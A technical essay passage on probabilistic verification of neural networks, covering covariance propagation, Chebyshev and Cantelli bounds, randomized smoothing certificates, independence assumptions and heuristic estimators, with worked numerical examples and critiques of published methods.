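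Without normality we still know the average of $Q$, which is $d$ for every distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. A quantity that is never negative and averages $d$ can reach $t$ at most a fraction $d/t$ of the time, so

$$\Pr(Q \ge t) \le \frac{d}{t}.$$

This is the multivariate Chebyshev bound. For ten outputs and a 1% chance of landing outside, it requires $t = 1{,}000$. The resulting ellipsoid is 6.6 times as long in every direction as the Gaussian one and has about 150 million times its volume. The moments alone don't guarantee a smaller one. An output that equals $\mu$ 99% of the time and otherwise lands on the surface of the large ellipsoid, equally often on all sides, can have exactly this mean and covariance.

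Semidefinite programming, the approach of Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas, also produces output ellipsoids, but it does not derive them from propagated moments.

### One score against another

A classifier doesn't need an ellipsoid, because its output region has flat sides. For the noisy 3, the condition for digit $j$ is that the margin $y_3 - y_j$ is positive. The mean of the margin is $\mu_3 - \mu_j$ and its variance is $\Sigma_{33} + \Sigma_{jj} - 2\Sigma_{3j}$. If the scores are jointly normal,

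$$\Pr(y_3 > y_j) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_3 - \mu_j}{\sqrt{\Sigma_{33} + \Sigma_{jj} - 2\Sigma_{3j}}}\right).$$

The covariance term is subtracted in the variance of the difference between two scores, so two scores that rise and fall together are less likely to swap order than two independent scores with the same variances.

Cantelli's inequality is the counterpart for an unknown distribution. If a margin has mean $m > 0$ and variance $v$, then

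$$\Pr(\text{margin} \le 0) \le \frac{v}{v + m^2}.$$

If a margin's mean is three standard deviations above zero, the Gaussian formula gives a failure probability of 0.13%, while Cantelli's inequality guarantees only that it is at most 10%.

The classifier answers "3" only when all nine margins are positive. The probability that at least one fails is at most the sum of the nine failure probabilities, however the scores depend on one another. The table shows how many standard deviations above zero each mean margin must be for a 99% claim.

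| Claim | Gaussian output | Any distribution with the same moments |
|---|---|---|
| One margin is positive | 2.33 | 9.95 |
| All nine are positive, with a ninth of the 1% allowed for each | 3.06 | 30.0 |
| The whole ten-dimensional ellipsoid lies in the region | 4.82 | 31.6 |

Going through the ellipsoid is clearly wasteful when the output is Gaussian, but it adds little to the requirement when the distribution is unknown, because the requirement is around 30 standard deviations with or without the ellipsoid.

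Checking only the digit with the second-highest mean score is not enough, because another digit may be more likely to outscore the top one. Suppose the margin of 3's score over 8's has mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5, and its margin over 5's has mean 3 and standard deviation 1.5. The runner-up is 8, but if both margins are Gaussian, 8 outscores 3 in about 0.003% of cases and 5 does so in 2.3%.

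### The tail of the two-neuron sum

The two-neuron example shows how much the Gaussian assumption can matter even when the moments are exact. The sum $s = a_1 + a_2$ of two ReLU outputs has mean 0.798 and variance 0.972. Suppose the claim is that $s$ stays below 3, which is 2.23 standard deviations above the mean. The Gaussian formula gives a 1.3% probability that $s$ exceeds 3, while Cantelli's inequality gives an upper bound of 16.7%.

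The true probability that $s$ exceeds 3 is about $1 - \Phi(\sqrt{3})$, or 4.2%. When $s$ exceeds 3, both neurons are almost always active, and $s$ then equals $z_1 + z_2$, the sum of the pre-activations, which is normal with mean 0 and variance 3. The cases with only one active neuron add at most about 0.01 percentage points.

The Gaussian formula therefore understates the risk by a factor of three even with exact moments, and a certificate based on it would be false. Cantelli's bound is correct but four times the true risk. The Gaussian formula's relative error grows further out in the tail. For a limit of 4, it gives 0.06%, while the true risk is 1.0%, about 18 times as much. Below the mean, it overstates the tail probability, giving $s$ a 21% chance of being negative when $s$ is never negative.

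The margin of a wide network sums many more terms, so its distribution should be closer to normal near the middle, but in the tail a small absolute error can still be a large relative one. The 1% variance errors that Wright, Nakahira and Moura measured matter much less, changing the Gaussian failure probability by about 9% of its value when the mean margin is four standard deviations above zero.

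### Why the inequalities need the true moments

Cantelli's inequality holds for any distribution, but $m$ and $v$ must be its true mean and variance. From the second hidden layer on, covariance propagation only estimates them, so a bound computed from these estimates is not guaranteed to be sound.

In Kuang and Lin's counterexample with $\alpha = 1$, the true output is always 0, but the computed mean is 0.023 and the computed variance is 0.022. From these values, Cantelli's inequality gives a probability of at most 97.7% that the output is zero or less. The true probability is 100%, so the bound is false.

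The moments need not be exact, because the bound remains valid if their errors can only make it looser. If the true mean margin is at least $m$ and its true variance is at most $v$, then $v/(v+m^2)$ is still a valid bound. For several outputs, write $\hat\Sigma \succeq \Sigma$ when every weighted sum of the outputs has at least as much variance under $\hat\Sigma$ as under $\Sigma$. The Chebyshev bound remains valid with such a $\hat\Sigma$ in place of $\Sigma$, provided the mean is exact. A method that provably overestimated the covariance at every layer would therefore be useful even if it were inaccurate. The best-known attempt to propagate covariances through large image classifiers used this idea for randomized smoothing.

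### Randomized smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any classifier $f$ and build a second one, the smoothed classifier $g$. To classify an image $x$, $g$ returns the class that $f$ most often returns when we add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each pixel. Let $p_A$ be the probability of that class and $p_B$ the probability of the runner-up. Then $g$ gives the same answer for every image closer to $x$ than

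$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big),$$

where distance is the square root of the summed squared pixel changes. $R$ is the certified radius. Since $p_B$ is at most $1 - p_A$, the simpler $R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ is also valid when $p_A$ exceeds one half.

The proof compares $f$ with the worst classifier that has the same $p_A$. Move the image by $\delta$ and ask which classifier would lose the most probability for class A. Cohen and colleagues show that it is one with a flat boundary perpendicular to $\delta$. After the move, this classifier still returns class A with probability

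$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\lVert\delta\rVert}{\sigma}\right),$$

which stays above one half as long as $\lVert\delta\rVert < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. No other classifier with this $p_A$ can do worse, so the result needs no assumption about the network. It is also tight, because nobody can certify a larger ball from these probabilities alone.

For the noisy 3, $p_A$ is the probability that a probabilistic certificate bounds. If it is at least 0.99 with $\sigma = 0.1$, the smoothed classifier $g$ returns 3 everywhere within a distance of 0.23. A probabilistic claim about $f$ thus gives a worst-case guarantee for $g$ against perturbations chosen by an attacker, but no such guarantee for $f$ itself.

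The simpler formula discards some information. It gives no radius when $p_A$ is at most one half, but the runner-up version still can, as *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points out. For example, with $p_A = 0.45$ and $p_B = 0.20$, the runner-up version certifies a radius of $0.36\sigma$.

Both formulas need a lower bound on $p_A$, because an overestimate makes the radius too large. Cohen and colleagues obtained this bound by sampling. They used 100 noisy copies of each image to guess the most likely class and another 100,000 to bound its probability, allowing a 0.1% chance of a wrong radius. This took 15 seconds per image on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Large radii need many samples. Certifying a radius of $4\sigma$ takes about 100,000 noisy copies even if they all get the same label.

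In return, the method worked on networks too large for the worst-case provers of the time. On ImageNet, the smoothed classifier was correct and certified within a radius of 0.5 for 49% of the test images.

### One covariance matrix for all pixels

Sampling also adds computation to training. *MACER* (2020) trains a network to have a larger certified radius, using a loss that penalises correctly classified images whose radius is too small. A count of correct labels over noisy copies of an image has no useful gradient, so the method averages the copies' softmax scores instead. It uses 16 copies of each image on CIFAR-10 and 2 on ImageNet.

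Zhen, Chakraborty and Singh (2021), in *Simpler Certified Radius Maximization by Propagating Covariances*, replaced these noisy copies with one propagated distribution. They computed $p_A$ from the class-margin formula above. Since $\Phi^{-1}$ undoes $\Phi$, the certified radius becomes

$$R = \sigma \times \frac{\text{mean margin}}{\text{standard deviation of the margin}},$$

which has a gradient and involves no random draws. They used only the margin over the class with the second-highest mean. The probability of beating one rival is never lower than the probability of beating all of them, so even with a perfectly Gaussian output this is an upper limit on $p_A$, where the theorem needs a lower one.

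Zhen and colleagues could not propagate the full covariance matrix because it was too large. In the 18-layer network they used for ImageNet, the first convolution produces $112 \times 112 \times 64$ values, or about 800,000. The covariance matrix of these values would have about 645 billion entries and occupy 2.6 terabytes at four bytes per entry. Zhen and colleagues used two simplifications to reduce it to 64 by 64 entries.

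One is a shared covariance matrix. At each pixel position, a convolutional layer has one value per channel (64 in this case), and all positions use the same weights. If the network were linear and the input noise equal at every pixel, the covariance between channels would be the same at every position, apart from effects at the image border. A single matrix could then serve the whole layer. A ReLU makes the covariance vary by position, because its output variance depends on the neuron's mean, which differs from pixel to pixel. They therefore pass the covariance through the ReLU unchanged and update only the mean, using the exact formula. They reason that a ReLU never increases a neuron's variance, so the old covariance should be an upper bound on the new one.

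The other simplification removes the correlations between neighbouring pixels. Two numbers with variance 1 and correlation $r$ have the covariance matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & r \\ r & 1 \end{pmatrix} \preceq (1 + |r|) \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

A weighted sum of the two correlated numbers never has more variance than the same sum of two independent numbers with variance $1 + |r|$. In 2001, Hanebeck, Briechle and Horn proved a general version of this bound for two random vectors. Zhen and colleagues assume that no correlation between pixels exceeds some $r_{\max}$, treat the pixels as independent, and multiply the covariance after each convolution by $1 + r_{\max}$.

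### Does the inflated covariance stay an upper bound?

An affine map preserves $\hat\Sigma \succeq \Sigma$. Any weighted sum of the map's outputs is, up to a constant, a weighted sum of its inputs, and the variance of every such input sum is at least as large under $\hat\Sigma$ as under $\Sigma$. The inflation argument is therefore valid for an affine map of two correlated pixels.

A convolution usually combines more than two pixels, and then the factor $1 + r_{\max}$ is too small. Suppose a 3 by 3 kernel adds nine pixels, each with variance 1, and every pair has correlation 0.2. The true variance of the sum is $9 + 72 \times 0.2 = 23.4$. The rule gives $1.2 \times 9 = 10.8$, less than half the true value. For nine pixels, the factor would have to be $1 + 8r_{\max}$, which is 2.6 here.

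The ReLU step fails for a different reason. A ReLU can increase the variance of a sum of neurons, even though it cannot increase the variance of a single neuron. Suppose $x$ is a standard normal variable and two channels have pre-activations $x$ and $-x$. Their sum is always zero, so its variance is zero. After the ReLUs, the sum is $|x|$, whose variance is 0.36. The unchanged covariance matrix still gives the sum a variance of zero, and multiplying by $1 + r_{\max}$ leaves it at zero. The variance of the sum can also increase when the pre-activations are not perfectly opposed. At a correlation of −0.9, it rises from 0.20 to 0.37.

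Two other steps also assume independence without any inflation. Average pooling over $k^2$ pixels divides the covariance by $k^2$, which is correct only if the pixels are uncorrelated. At a residual connection, Zhen and colleagues add the covariances of the two branches, although both branches depend on the same earlier activations.

Even with a valid upper bound on the covariance, inflating the covariance would shift the means, because the average output of a ReLU depends on its input's variance. For a pre-activation with mean zero, doubling the variance raises the average output by 41%. Nothing in the method controls whether this shift raises or lowers the final margin.

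The tracked variance may still be large enough in practice. Zhen and colleagues compared it with the variance across 1,000 noise samples in the 18-layer ImageNet network, and the tracked variance was larger in all five layers they list. The excess was 5% in layer 1, 79% in layer 13 and 70% in layer 17. This is probably because the ReLU rule usually overestimates variance by a wide margin. ReLU reduces the variance of a neuron with mean zero to 34% of its original value, but the rule leaves it unchanged.

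This slack grows with depth. In a deeper network, Zhen and colleagues found that the tracked variance was 15% above the sampled variance in layer 1 and 5.6 times as large in layer 33. If the variance of the final margin were also 5.6 times too large, the computed radius would be less than half the radius given by the true variance. For this reason, they list very deep networks, such as the 101-layer ResNet, as a limitation.

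The method therefore tends to overestimate variances but is not guaranteed to, and it gets less accurate with depth, so it is a poor basis for a certificate. A training loss has lower requirements, since it only has to push the weights in a useful direction.

### What the method achieved

Zhen and colleagues trained with propagation but computed every published certified radius with the sampling code of Cohen and colleagues. The radii are therefore as reliable as in ordinary randomized smoothing, regardless of any errors in the propagation. This also means the results are evidence about propagation as a training signal, not about its accuracy as a verifier.

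The table shows their results for a noise level of 0.5. The first number is the average certified radius over the test images, with misclassified images counting as zero. The second is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certified radius above 0.5. Places365 is a dataset of scene photographs.

| Dataset | Training on noisy images, Cohen and colleagues | Sampled radius, *MACER* | Propagated covariance, Zhen and colleagues |
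|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.491; 41% | 0.726; 53% | 0.543; 43% |
| ImageNet | 0.494; 34% | 0.553; 39% | 0.560; 39% |
| Places365 | 0.484; 35% | 0.533; 37% | 0.597; 39% |

Propagation was slightly better than sampling on the two larger datasets and clearly worse on CIFAR-10. At a noise level of 0.25 the gap on CIFAR-10 was smaller, with average radii of 0.518 and 0.556.

The CIFAR-10 comparison may not be fair. Zhen and colleagues state that they ran all three methods on the 18-layer network, but their CIFAR-10 figures for the two older methods are identical to those *MACER* reports for a 110-layer network. If they copied these figures, part of the gap comes from the difference in networks. On ImageNet, the figures differ from the original ones. With a 50-layer network, *MACER* had reached an average radius of 0.831 at the same noise level, so the 0.560 in the table was well below the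 best result at the time.

Average radius is also a questionable measure. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) prove in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* that a trivial classifier can have an arbitrarily large average radius, and that the measure is extremely sensitive to gains on easy images. They also found that training methods that raised the average radius made networks less robust on hard images. The CIFAR-10 results show a similar pattern. Propagation raised the average radius from 0.491 to 0.543 compared with plain training on noisy images, but the share of images labelled correctly at all fell from 65% to 58%.

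The main benefit was faster training, up to 5 times faster than with *MACER* on CIFAR-10 and 1.5 times faster on the larger datasets. A larger speedup on CIFAR-10 is expected, because propagation replaced 16 noisy copies of each image there and only 2 on the larger datasets. Certification was no faster, since it still used the sampling procedure.

Zhen and colleagues chose the correlation limit through an experiment on Places365. They trained with $r_{\max}$ set to 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and the average radius was 0.509, 0.565, 0.597, 0.573 and 0.520, respectively. The table reports the result for 0.2. Some inflation evidently helps training, but a limit selected for the best result is a tuning parameter, and a bound would have to come from the actual correlations between pixels.

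They also report that the average radius on ImageNet fell from 0.560 to 0.519 when the noise level rose from 0.5 to 1.0, and attribute the drop to the Gaussian assumption. That explanation is doubtful, because the radius also fell for the two methods that don't make this assumption, from 0.553 to 0.517 for *MACER* and from 0.494 to 0.345 for plain noise training.

### Later attempts to avoid sampling

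*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) uses propagated moments for the certificate itself. The method linearises all layers but the last around the clean image, which gives a Gaussian approximation for the class scores, much like the low-compute rule of Petersen, Mishra and colleagues. It adds a term for uncertainty about the last layer's weights, then converts the Gaussian into a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over lists of probabilities that sum to 1. This conversion uses the variances of the scores but ignores their covariances, which the class-margin formula needs.

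To get a lower bound on $p_A$, Lin and colleagues draw samples from the Dirichlet distribution and compute a confidence interval for how often class A has the highest probability. These draws take little compute because they don't involve the network. They report certification nearly ten times faster than ordinary smoothing, and up to 494 times faster on small devices such as a Raspberry Pi.

But the interval covers only the error from drawing a limited number of samples. With unlimited draws it would shrink to the Dirichlet distribution's value of $p_A$, which could be higher than the network's true $p_A$. Lin and colleagues offer a theoretical justification for their certificates, but it is sound in the sense used here only if it bounds the errors of the linearisation and of the conversion for the network in question. They also report stronger certified robustness than ordinary smoothing,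 without training on noisy images. This calls for caution because 100,000 real samples determine $p_A$ quite precisely, and a calculation that gives a much higher value for the same classifier and noise is probably overestimating it.

*Accelerated Smoothing* (2024) replaces the calculation with a second network, trained to predict the class counts that sampling would produce. The prediction takes a single pass, but Lin and colleagues note that it has no formal guarantee.

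Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026), in *RRISE*, added the missing safeguard. Their second network predicts the top-class probability, and they compare its predictions with sampled lower bounds on a separate set of images. From the differences they compute a single correction, large enough that the prediction minus the correction stays below the true $p_A$ with a chosen probability. They then use the corrected value in the radius formula. Across several image datasets, the share of images certified correctly was within 0.84 percentage points of that from ordinary sampling, with one network pass per image instead of up to 10,000. Counting the initial sampling and training, the method saves computation after about 100,000 classified images.

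This guarantee holds with high probability for an image drawn at random from the same source as the calibration images. Unlike the guarantee from sampling, it does not hold separately for every image. If the second network is overconfident about one unusual kind of image, most radii for that kind can be wrong while the overall guarantee still holds.

Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, make the same trade openly. They replace the full certificate, which is slow, with a fast test and calibrate it so that, on average over future inputs, it approves a prediction that an attacker has changed at most 5% of the time. On ImageNet, with noise level 0.5 and a radius of 0.14, ordinary smoothing with 2,000 passes per image certified 70% of the images. The fast test certified 56% with 51 passes per image, 50 of them to choose the label. Running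 the full certificate on the images the fast test had rejected raised the share to 72%, using an average of 829 passes per image.

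## What is presumed independent of what

Saying that a verification method "assumes independence" can refer to any of four assumptions:

- Neurons in the same layer are independent of one another.
- Neurons in the same layer may be correlated, but they have no dependence beyond their covariances. This is the Gaussian approximation.
- The errors that the calculation makes at successive layers are unrelated.
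- The coordinates of the input are independent.

Covariance propagation needs only the Gaussian approximation to produce its estimate. Some methods that need less computation also treat neurons as independent. Whether errors are unrelated matters for judging how far off the final estimate could be. Independence of the inputs is usually part of the claim being verified.

### Leaving out the covariances

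The variance of a weighted sum of activations has two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}\Big(\sum_i w_i a_i\Big) = \sum_i w_i^2 \operatorname{Var}(a_i) + \sum_{i \ne j} w_i w_j \operatorname{Cov}(a_i, a_j).$$

The diagonal approximation, which Gast and Roth used in 2018, keeps each neuron's variance and drops the covariances between neurons. It stores one variance per neuron instead of a full covariance matrix, and its affine step takes about as much arithmetic as running one input through the layer.

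In the two-neuron example, $a_1$ and $a_2$ each have variance 0.341, and their covariance is 0.145. Their sum $s$ has variance 0.972, but the diagonal approximation gives 0.682. With this smaller variance, the Gaussian formula gives a 0.4% probability that $s$ exceeds 3, about a tenth of the true 4.2%.

For the difference $a_1 - a_2$, the diagonal approximation instead overestimates the variance, again giving 0.682 when the true value is 0.391. For the margin between two scores, dropping the covariance makes a certificate overestimate the risk if the scores tend to rise and fall together, and underestimate it if they tend to move in opposite directions.

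Weak correlations matter too, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the width. For example, if 100 neurons each have variance 1, every pair has correlation 0.1, and the next neuron adds them all with weight 1, the variance of the sum is 1,090, but the diagonal approximation gives 100. The error also depends on the weights. If half of them are 1 and half are −1, the true variance is 90, so the approximation is only 11% too high.

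### Keeping each neuron's full distribution

A method can also treat neurons as independent without treating them as normal. In *Probabilistic Verification of ReLU Neural Networks via Characteristic Functions*, Pilipovsky, Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues (2023) propagate each neuron's full distribution, represented by its characteristic function, the average of $e^{itx}$ for each frequency $t$. This function determines the distribution of $x$ and exists even for the Cauchy distribution, which has no mean or variance for covariance propagation to start from.

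For a single neuron, the ReLU step is exact apart from numerical error. The affine step would also be exact if the method kept the joint characteristic function of the whole layer, but that is a function of $n$ frequencies, and a grid with 100 points per frequency would need $100^n$ points. Pilipovsky and colleagues therefore multiply the neurons' separate characteristic functions:

$$\varphi_{z_j}(t) = e^{itb_j} \prod_{\ell} \varphi_{a_\ell}(W_{j\ell}\, t).$$

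This product rule holds for independent activations but not in general. The paper lists it among the standard properties of characteristic functions without stating the independence condition.

The two-neuron example separates the effect of this assumption from that of the Gaussian approximation. Every calculation in the table uses the correct mean and variance for each neuron.

| Treatment of $a_1$ and $a_2$ | Probability that $s$ exceeds 3 |
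|---|---|
| True joint distribution | 4.2% |
| True separate distributions, independent | 1.8% |
| True covariance, jointly normal | 1.3% |
| Independent and normal | 0.4% |

Here, keeping the shapes and dropping the covariance works slightly better than the reverse, though both underestimate the risk by more than half. With more neurons the order could easily change, because a sum of many terms depends less on their individual shapes and includes more covariances.

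Pilipovsky and colleagues tested their method on random networks with two Cauchy inputs, ten hidden neurons and one output. In one trial, they computed a 23.6% probability that the output was safe, while 10,000 samples gave 27.9%. The standard error of the sampled figure is about 0.45 percentage points, so sampling noise does not explain the gap. They attribute the method's errors to its numerical resolution, but a finer grid cannot remove the error from treating the ten hidden neurons as independent when they all depend on the same two inputs. The verdict in this trial was still right, because the network needed a probability of 95% to pass.

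### Uncorrelated but dependent

Covariance propagation keeps the covariances and gives up the rest of the dependence. How much that can be is clear from the earlier example of a normal number and its square, which have covariance zero. Let $X$ be standard normal, and rescale the square to have mean 0 and variance 1:

$$U = X, \qquad V = \frac{X^2 - 1}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

If $U$ and $V$ were jointly normal, they would be independent, and the probability that both exceed 2 would be $0.0228^2$, or about 0.05%. But $V$ exceeds 2 whenever $X$ is above 1.96, so both exceed 2 whenever $X$ does. The true probability is 2.3%, about 44 times as high.

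The error carries over to the weighted sums that the next layer receives. The Gaussian approximation gives $U + V$ a 0.23% chance of exceeding 4, but the true probability is 2.5%. Computing the covariance more precisely would not help, since it is already exactly zero.

Gabriel Wu's *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks* (2025) identifies precisely where covariance propagation discards such information. Each layer involves two operations. The first applies the layer to a Gaussian, which produces a non-Gaussian distribution. The second, which Wu calls projection, replaces that distribution with the closest Gaussian. The calculation would be exact without the projections. If closeness is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the non-Gaussian distribution to its replacement, the closest Gaussian is the one with the same mean and covariance.

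This is a better argument for matching moments than an appeal to the central limit theorem, because it holds at any width. But it applies to only one layer at a time, and making the best choice at every layer need not lead to a good final answer. In Kuang and Lin's counterexample, every layer uses the best choice, yet the computed output mean can be wrong by any amount.

Wu also considers projecting after each neuron instead of after each layer. The ReLU acts on one coordinate, a Gaussian replaces the result, and then the ReLU acts on the next coordinate. This avoids the two-variable integral, but each ReLU then only multiplies its neuron's covariances with all other neurons by the probability that the neuron is active. In the two-neuron example, the covariance falls from 0.5 to 0.25 to 0.125. This final value equals the leading term of Wright, Nakahira and Moura's series and is 14% below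 the true value of 0.145. The example supports Wu's preference for computing the integral numerically.

### Errors across layers

One way to estimate the error at the output is to measure the error of each layer's projection separately and take the square root of the sum of their squares. This is the usual rule for combining unrelated errors, so the estimate assumes that the layers' errors are unrelated. For 16 errors of equal size, the rule gives a total of four times one error, but if they all point the same way, the actual total is 16 times one error.

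A chain of single neurons shows how this can fail. A standard normal input passes through a ReLU, then through three more ReLUs with weight 1 and no bias. The later ReLUs change nothing, because their input is already zero or positive, so the true mean stays at 0.399. The Gaussian formulas instead give means of 0.485, 0.520 and 0.539 after the three later ReLUs. Each projection to a Gaussian puts some probability below zero, and the next ReLU moves that probability up to zero, which increases the mean. The three errors of 0.086, 0.035 and 0.019 add up to 0.140, while the square-root rule gives 0.095.

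### Correlated inputs

Covariance propagation accepts any input covariance matrix, so it does not need to assume that the input coordinates are independent. The method of Pilipovsky and colleagues requires independent input coordinates because it already multiplies separate characteristic functions in the first layer.

For the noisy 3, independent pixel noise is part of the input distribution $D$, but a real camera's noise may be correlated. With independent noise, the image's average brightness has a standard deviation of 0.0036. If every pair of pixels had a correlation of 0.1, say because the camera's exposure fluctuated, the standard deviation would be 0.032, about nine times as large. A neuron that responds to overall brightness would then receive far more noise than the certificate allows for.

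### A default that later arguments can overturn

All these assumptions are false in most networks, so it may seem odd to make them without first checking. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, defend the practice as a general way of reasoning about quantities that are too hard to compute. The three worked at the Alignment Research Center, a research organisation in Berkeley. Their rule, which they credit to a 2012 blog post by the mathematician Terence Tao, is to estimate

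$$\mathbb{E}[XY] \approx \mathbb{E}[X]\,\mathbb{E}[Y]$$

when nothing is known about how $X$ and $Y$ are related, and to revise the estimate once someone points out a relation.

Number theorists argue this way about twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2. A random number up to $N$ is prime with probability about $1/\ln N$. Treating "$x$ is prime" and "$x+2$ is prime" as independent gives about $N/(\ln N)^2$ such pairs up to $N$. But if $x$ is an odd prime, then $x+2$ is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Correcting for this and for other divisors raises the estimate by about 30%. The result agrees well with actual counts, although nobody has proved that there are infinitely many twin primes.

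The same calculation for $x$ and $x+1$ gives a 100% probability that there are infinitely many pairs in which both numbers are prime. In fact there is only one, 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. Christiano and colleagues use this case to distinguish uncertainty due to chance, which the calculated probability includes, from uncertainty about whether someone will notice a relation that changes the estimate, which it leaves out.

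The same applies to a probability from covariance propagation. If the calculation gives a 99.9% chance that the noisy 3 stays a 3, the remaining 0.1% is the calculated chance that the noise changes the classification. It doesn't account for any dependence between neurons that the calculation missed.

Assuming independence can give wrong answers even for small circuits. Christiano and colleagues describe a circuit with three random input bits, in which the final gate outputs 1 if exactly one of two earlier gates does. Treating every gate's inputs as independent gives each earlier gate a 3/8 probability of outputting 1, and the final gate a probability of 30/64, or 47%. The true value is 25%, because the two earlier gates share an input and usually agree.

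Accounting for a dependence doesn't always bring the estimate close to the truth. Wu describes estimating the number of valid Sudoku grids by treating the 27 rules, one for each row, column and box, as independent, which gives 0.00003 grids. Filling in the boxes correctly first, and then treating the rows and columns as independent, gives about 15,000. This is closer to the true number, about $7 \times 10^{21}$, but still more than $10^{17}$ times too small.

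Christiano and colleagues admit that sampling is more convincing where it works, since overlooked relations cannot distort its estimates. They want an alternative because sampling cannot distinguish a probability of $2^{-256}$ from one of $2^{-512}$ in any realistic time, and because it does not explain why a circuit behaves as it does. A calculation from the circuit's structure may provide that explanation.

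### From products to cumulants

The product rule covers two quantities, but a network relates many at once. If the covariances of $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ are known, the natural generalisation is to assume that the three have no further relation as a group. The third joint cumulant measures such a relation:

$$\kappa(X, Y, Z) = \mathbb{E}\big[(X-\mu_X)(Y-\mu_Y)(Z-\mu_Z)\big].$$

The third-order joint cumulant of three variables is zero if any one of them is independent of the other two. Higher-order joint cumulants are likewise zero if their variables can be split into two groups that are independent of each other. Christiano and colleagues propose setting every joint cumulant to zero unless someone has given a reason to compute it. Keeping the means and covariances and setting all higher cumulants to zero is the Gaussian approximation, because a Gaussian has no nonzero cumulants above the second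 order.

An appendix to their paper applies this to circuits that add and multiply numbers, starting from independent standard normal inputs. The simplest version tracks only means. It estimates the average of $z^2$ as $0 \times 0 = 0$ for a standard normal $z$, although the true average is 1. Covariance propagation corrects this, because the mean of a product is exactly $\mu_X\mu_Y + \operatorname{Cov}(X,Y)$. The approximation enters with the covariance between a product and a third quantity:

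$$\operatorname{Cov}(XY, Z) = \mu_X \operatorname{Cov}(Y,Z) + \mu_Y \operatorname{Cov}(X,Z) + \kappa(X,Y,Z).$$

Covariance propagation drops the last term. In the example with $U$ and $V$, the formula without that term gives $U^2$ and $V$ a covariance of zero, but their true covariance is $\sqrt{2}$ and their correlation is 1, since $V$ is $U^2$ shifted and rescaled.

The calculation can also track only some of the covariances. Christiano and colleagues call a list of pairs to track an "argument", and the calculation sets all other covariances to zero. A list that pairs each neuron only with itself gives the diagonal approximation, and a list of all pairs gives full covariance propagation. Extending the list to groups of three or more neurons gives cumulant propagation, whose error rates are known for some wide random networks. Treating neurons as "independent" or as "jointly normal" is therefore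 a choice of how many relations to track.

### What a heuristic estimator should do

The larger aim of Christiano and colleagues is a program they call a heuristic estimator, which would take a mathematical expression and a set of arguments about it and return a best guess of the expression's value. Unlike a proof checker, which gives no answer without a valid proof, it would always give a number and revise it as further arguments came in.

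In "Formalizing the Presumption of Independence", Christiano, Neyman and Xu list six properties that a heuristic estimator should have. It should estimate constants correctly, and its estimate of a weighted sum should be the weighted sum of its estimates. If an argument proves that a quantity cannot be negative, the estimate should not be negative. Adding irrelevant arguments should not change the estimate, and neither should repeating or reordering arguments. The estimator should also presume independence where no argument gives a reason to doubt it. They knew of no estimator with all six properties.

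Cumulant propagation fails on proofs. Take three quantities with mean 0 and variance 1, where $X$ and $Y$ have covariance 0.9, as do $Y$ and $Z$. If nobody has computed the covariance of $X$ and $Z$, the method sets it to zero and obtains

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(X - 2Y + Z)^2\big] = 6 - 3.6 - 3.6 + 0 = -1.2.$$

A square cannot have a negative average. The missing covariance between $X$ and $Z$ has to be large, because both are strongly correlated with $Y$. The maximum-entropy distribution sets it to $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$, which gives a reasonable average of 0.42.

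Full covariance propagation never gives a weighted sum negative variance, because its ReLU step computes the covariance matrix of an actual random vector, a Gaussian after a ReLU. Similar inconsistencies still arise with higher-order cumulants. Christiano and colleagues consider a variable with mean 0, variance 1, a fourth cumulant of 100, and third and fifth cumulants of zero. Setting the sixth cumulant to zero implies that a certain square has an average below −8,000. Maximum entropy does not help, because no distribution with these first five cumulants has the largest entropy. For circuits that output 0 or 1, the same kind of inconsistency can produce probabilities below 0 or above 1.

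They reject the easy repair of rounding a negative estimate up to zero because it would discard the information behind the estimate and assume that the omitted terms exactly cancel those already added. A simple version of this rounding would also break the rule for weighted sums.

They report, without giving the experiments, that covariance propagation is often much more reasonable than tracking means alone in small random circuits and shallow neural networks. They also note that it's easy to build circuits for which it does worse than no calculation at all. They believe that setting unknown cumulants to zero is better than nothing but not the right default.

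Wu's thesis narrows this programme to an existing method, covariance propagation. The method has one argument built into its design, the choice to describe every layer by a Gaussian, and needs no others to run. This makes it a usable algorithm, but it can't take account of an important three-way dependence in a network unless the algorithm itself is changed. Wu also tested simplified methods of this type on rare outputs of small language models. They did better than plain sampling, but importance sampling, which draws more of the inputs likely to produce the rare output, did better still.

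### Arguments chosen to mislead

A true heuristic argument can make an estimate worse, so it matters who chooses the arguments, whereas a valid proof is equally good whoever supplies it. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a sum of three numbers, each +1 or −1, with an initial estimate of 0. A proof that the first number is +1 raises the estimate to 1. If the other two are both −1, the sum is −1, and the proof has moved the estimate further from it.

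Anyone who can select the arguments can exploit this. Suppose a margin $a_1 + a_2 - a_3$ has mean 4 and each activation has variance 1. $a_1$ has covariance 0.4 with each of the others, and $a_2$ and $a_3$ are uncorrelated. The effects of the two covariances cancel, so the margin has variance 3, and the Gaussian formula gives a failure probability of 1.05%. If a developer points out only the covariance between $a_1$ and $a_3$, and states it correctly, the estimated variance falls to 2.2 and the failure probability to 0.35%. The network then appears to meet a 99% requirement that it misses when the same formula includes all the covariances.

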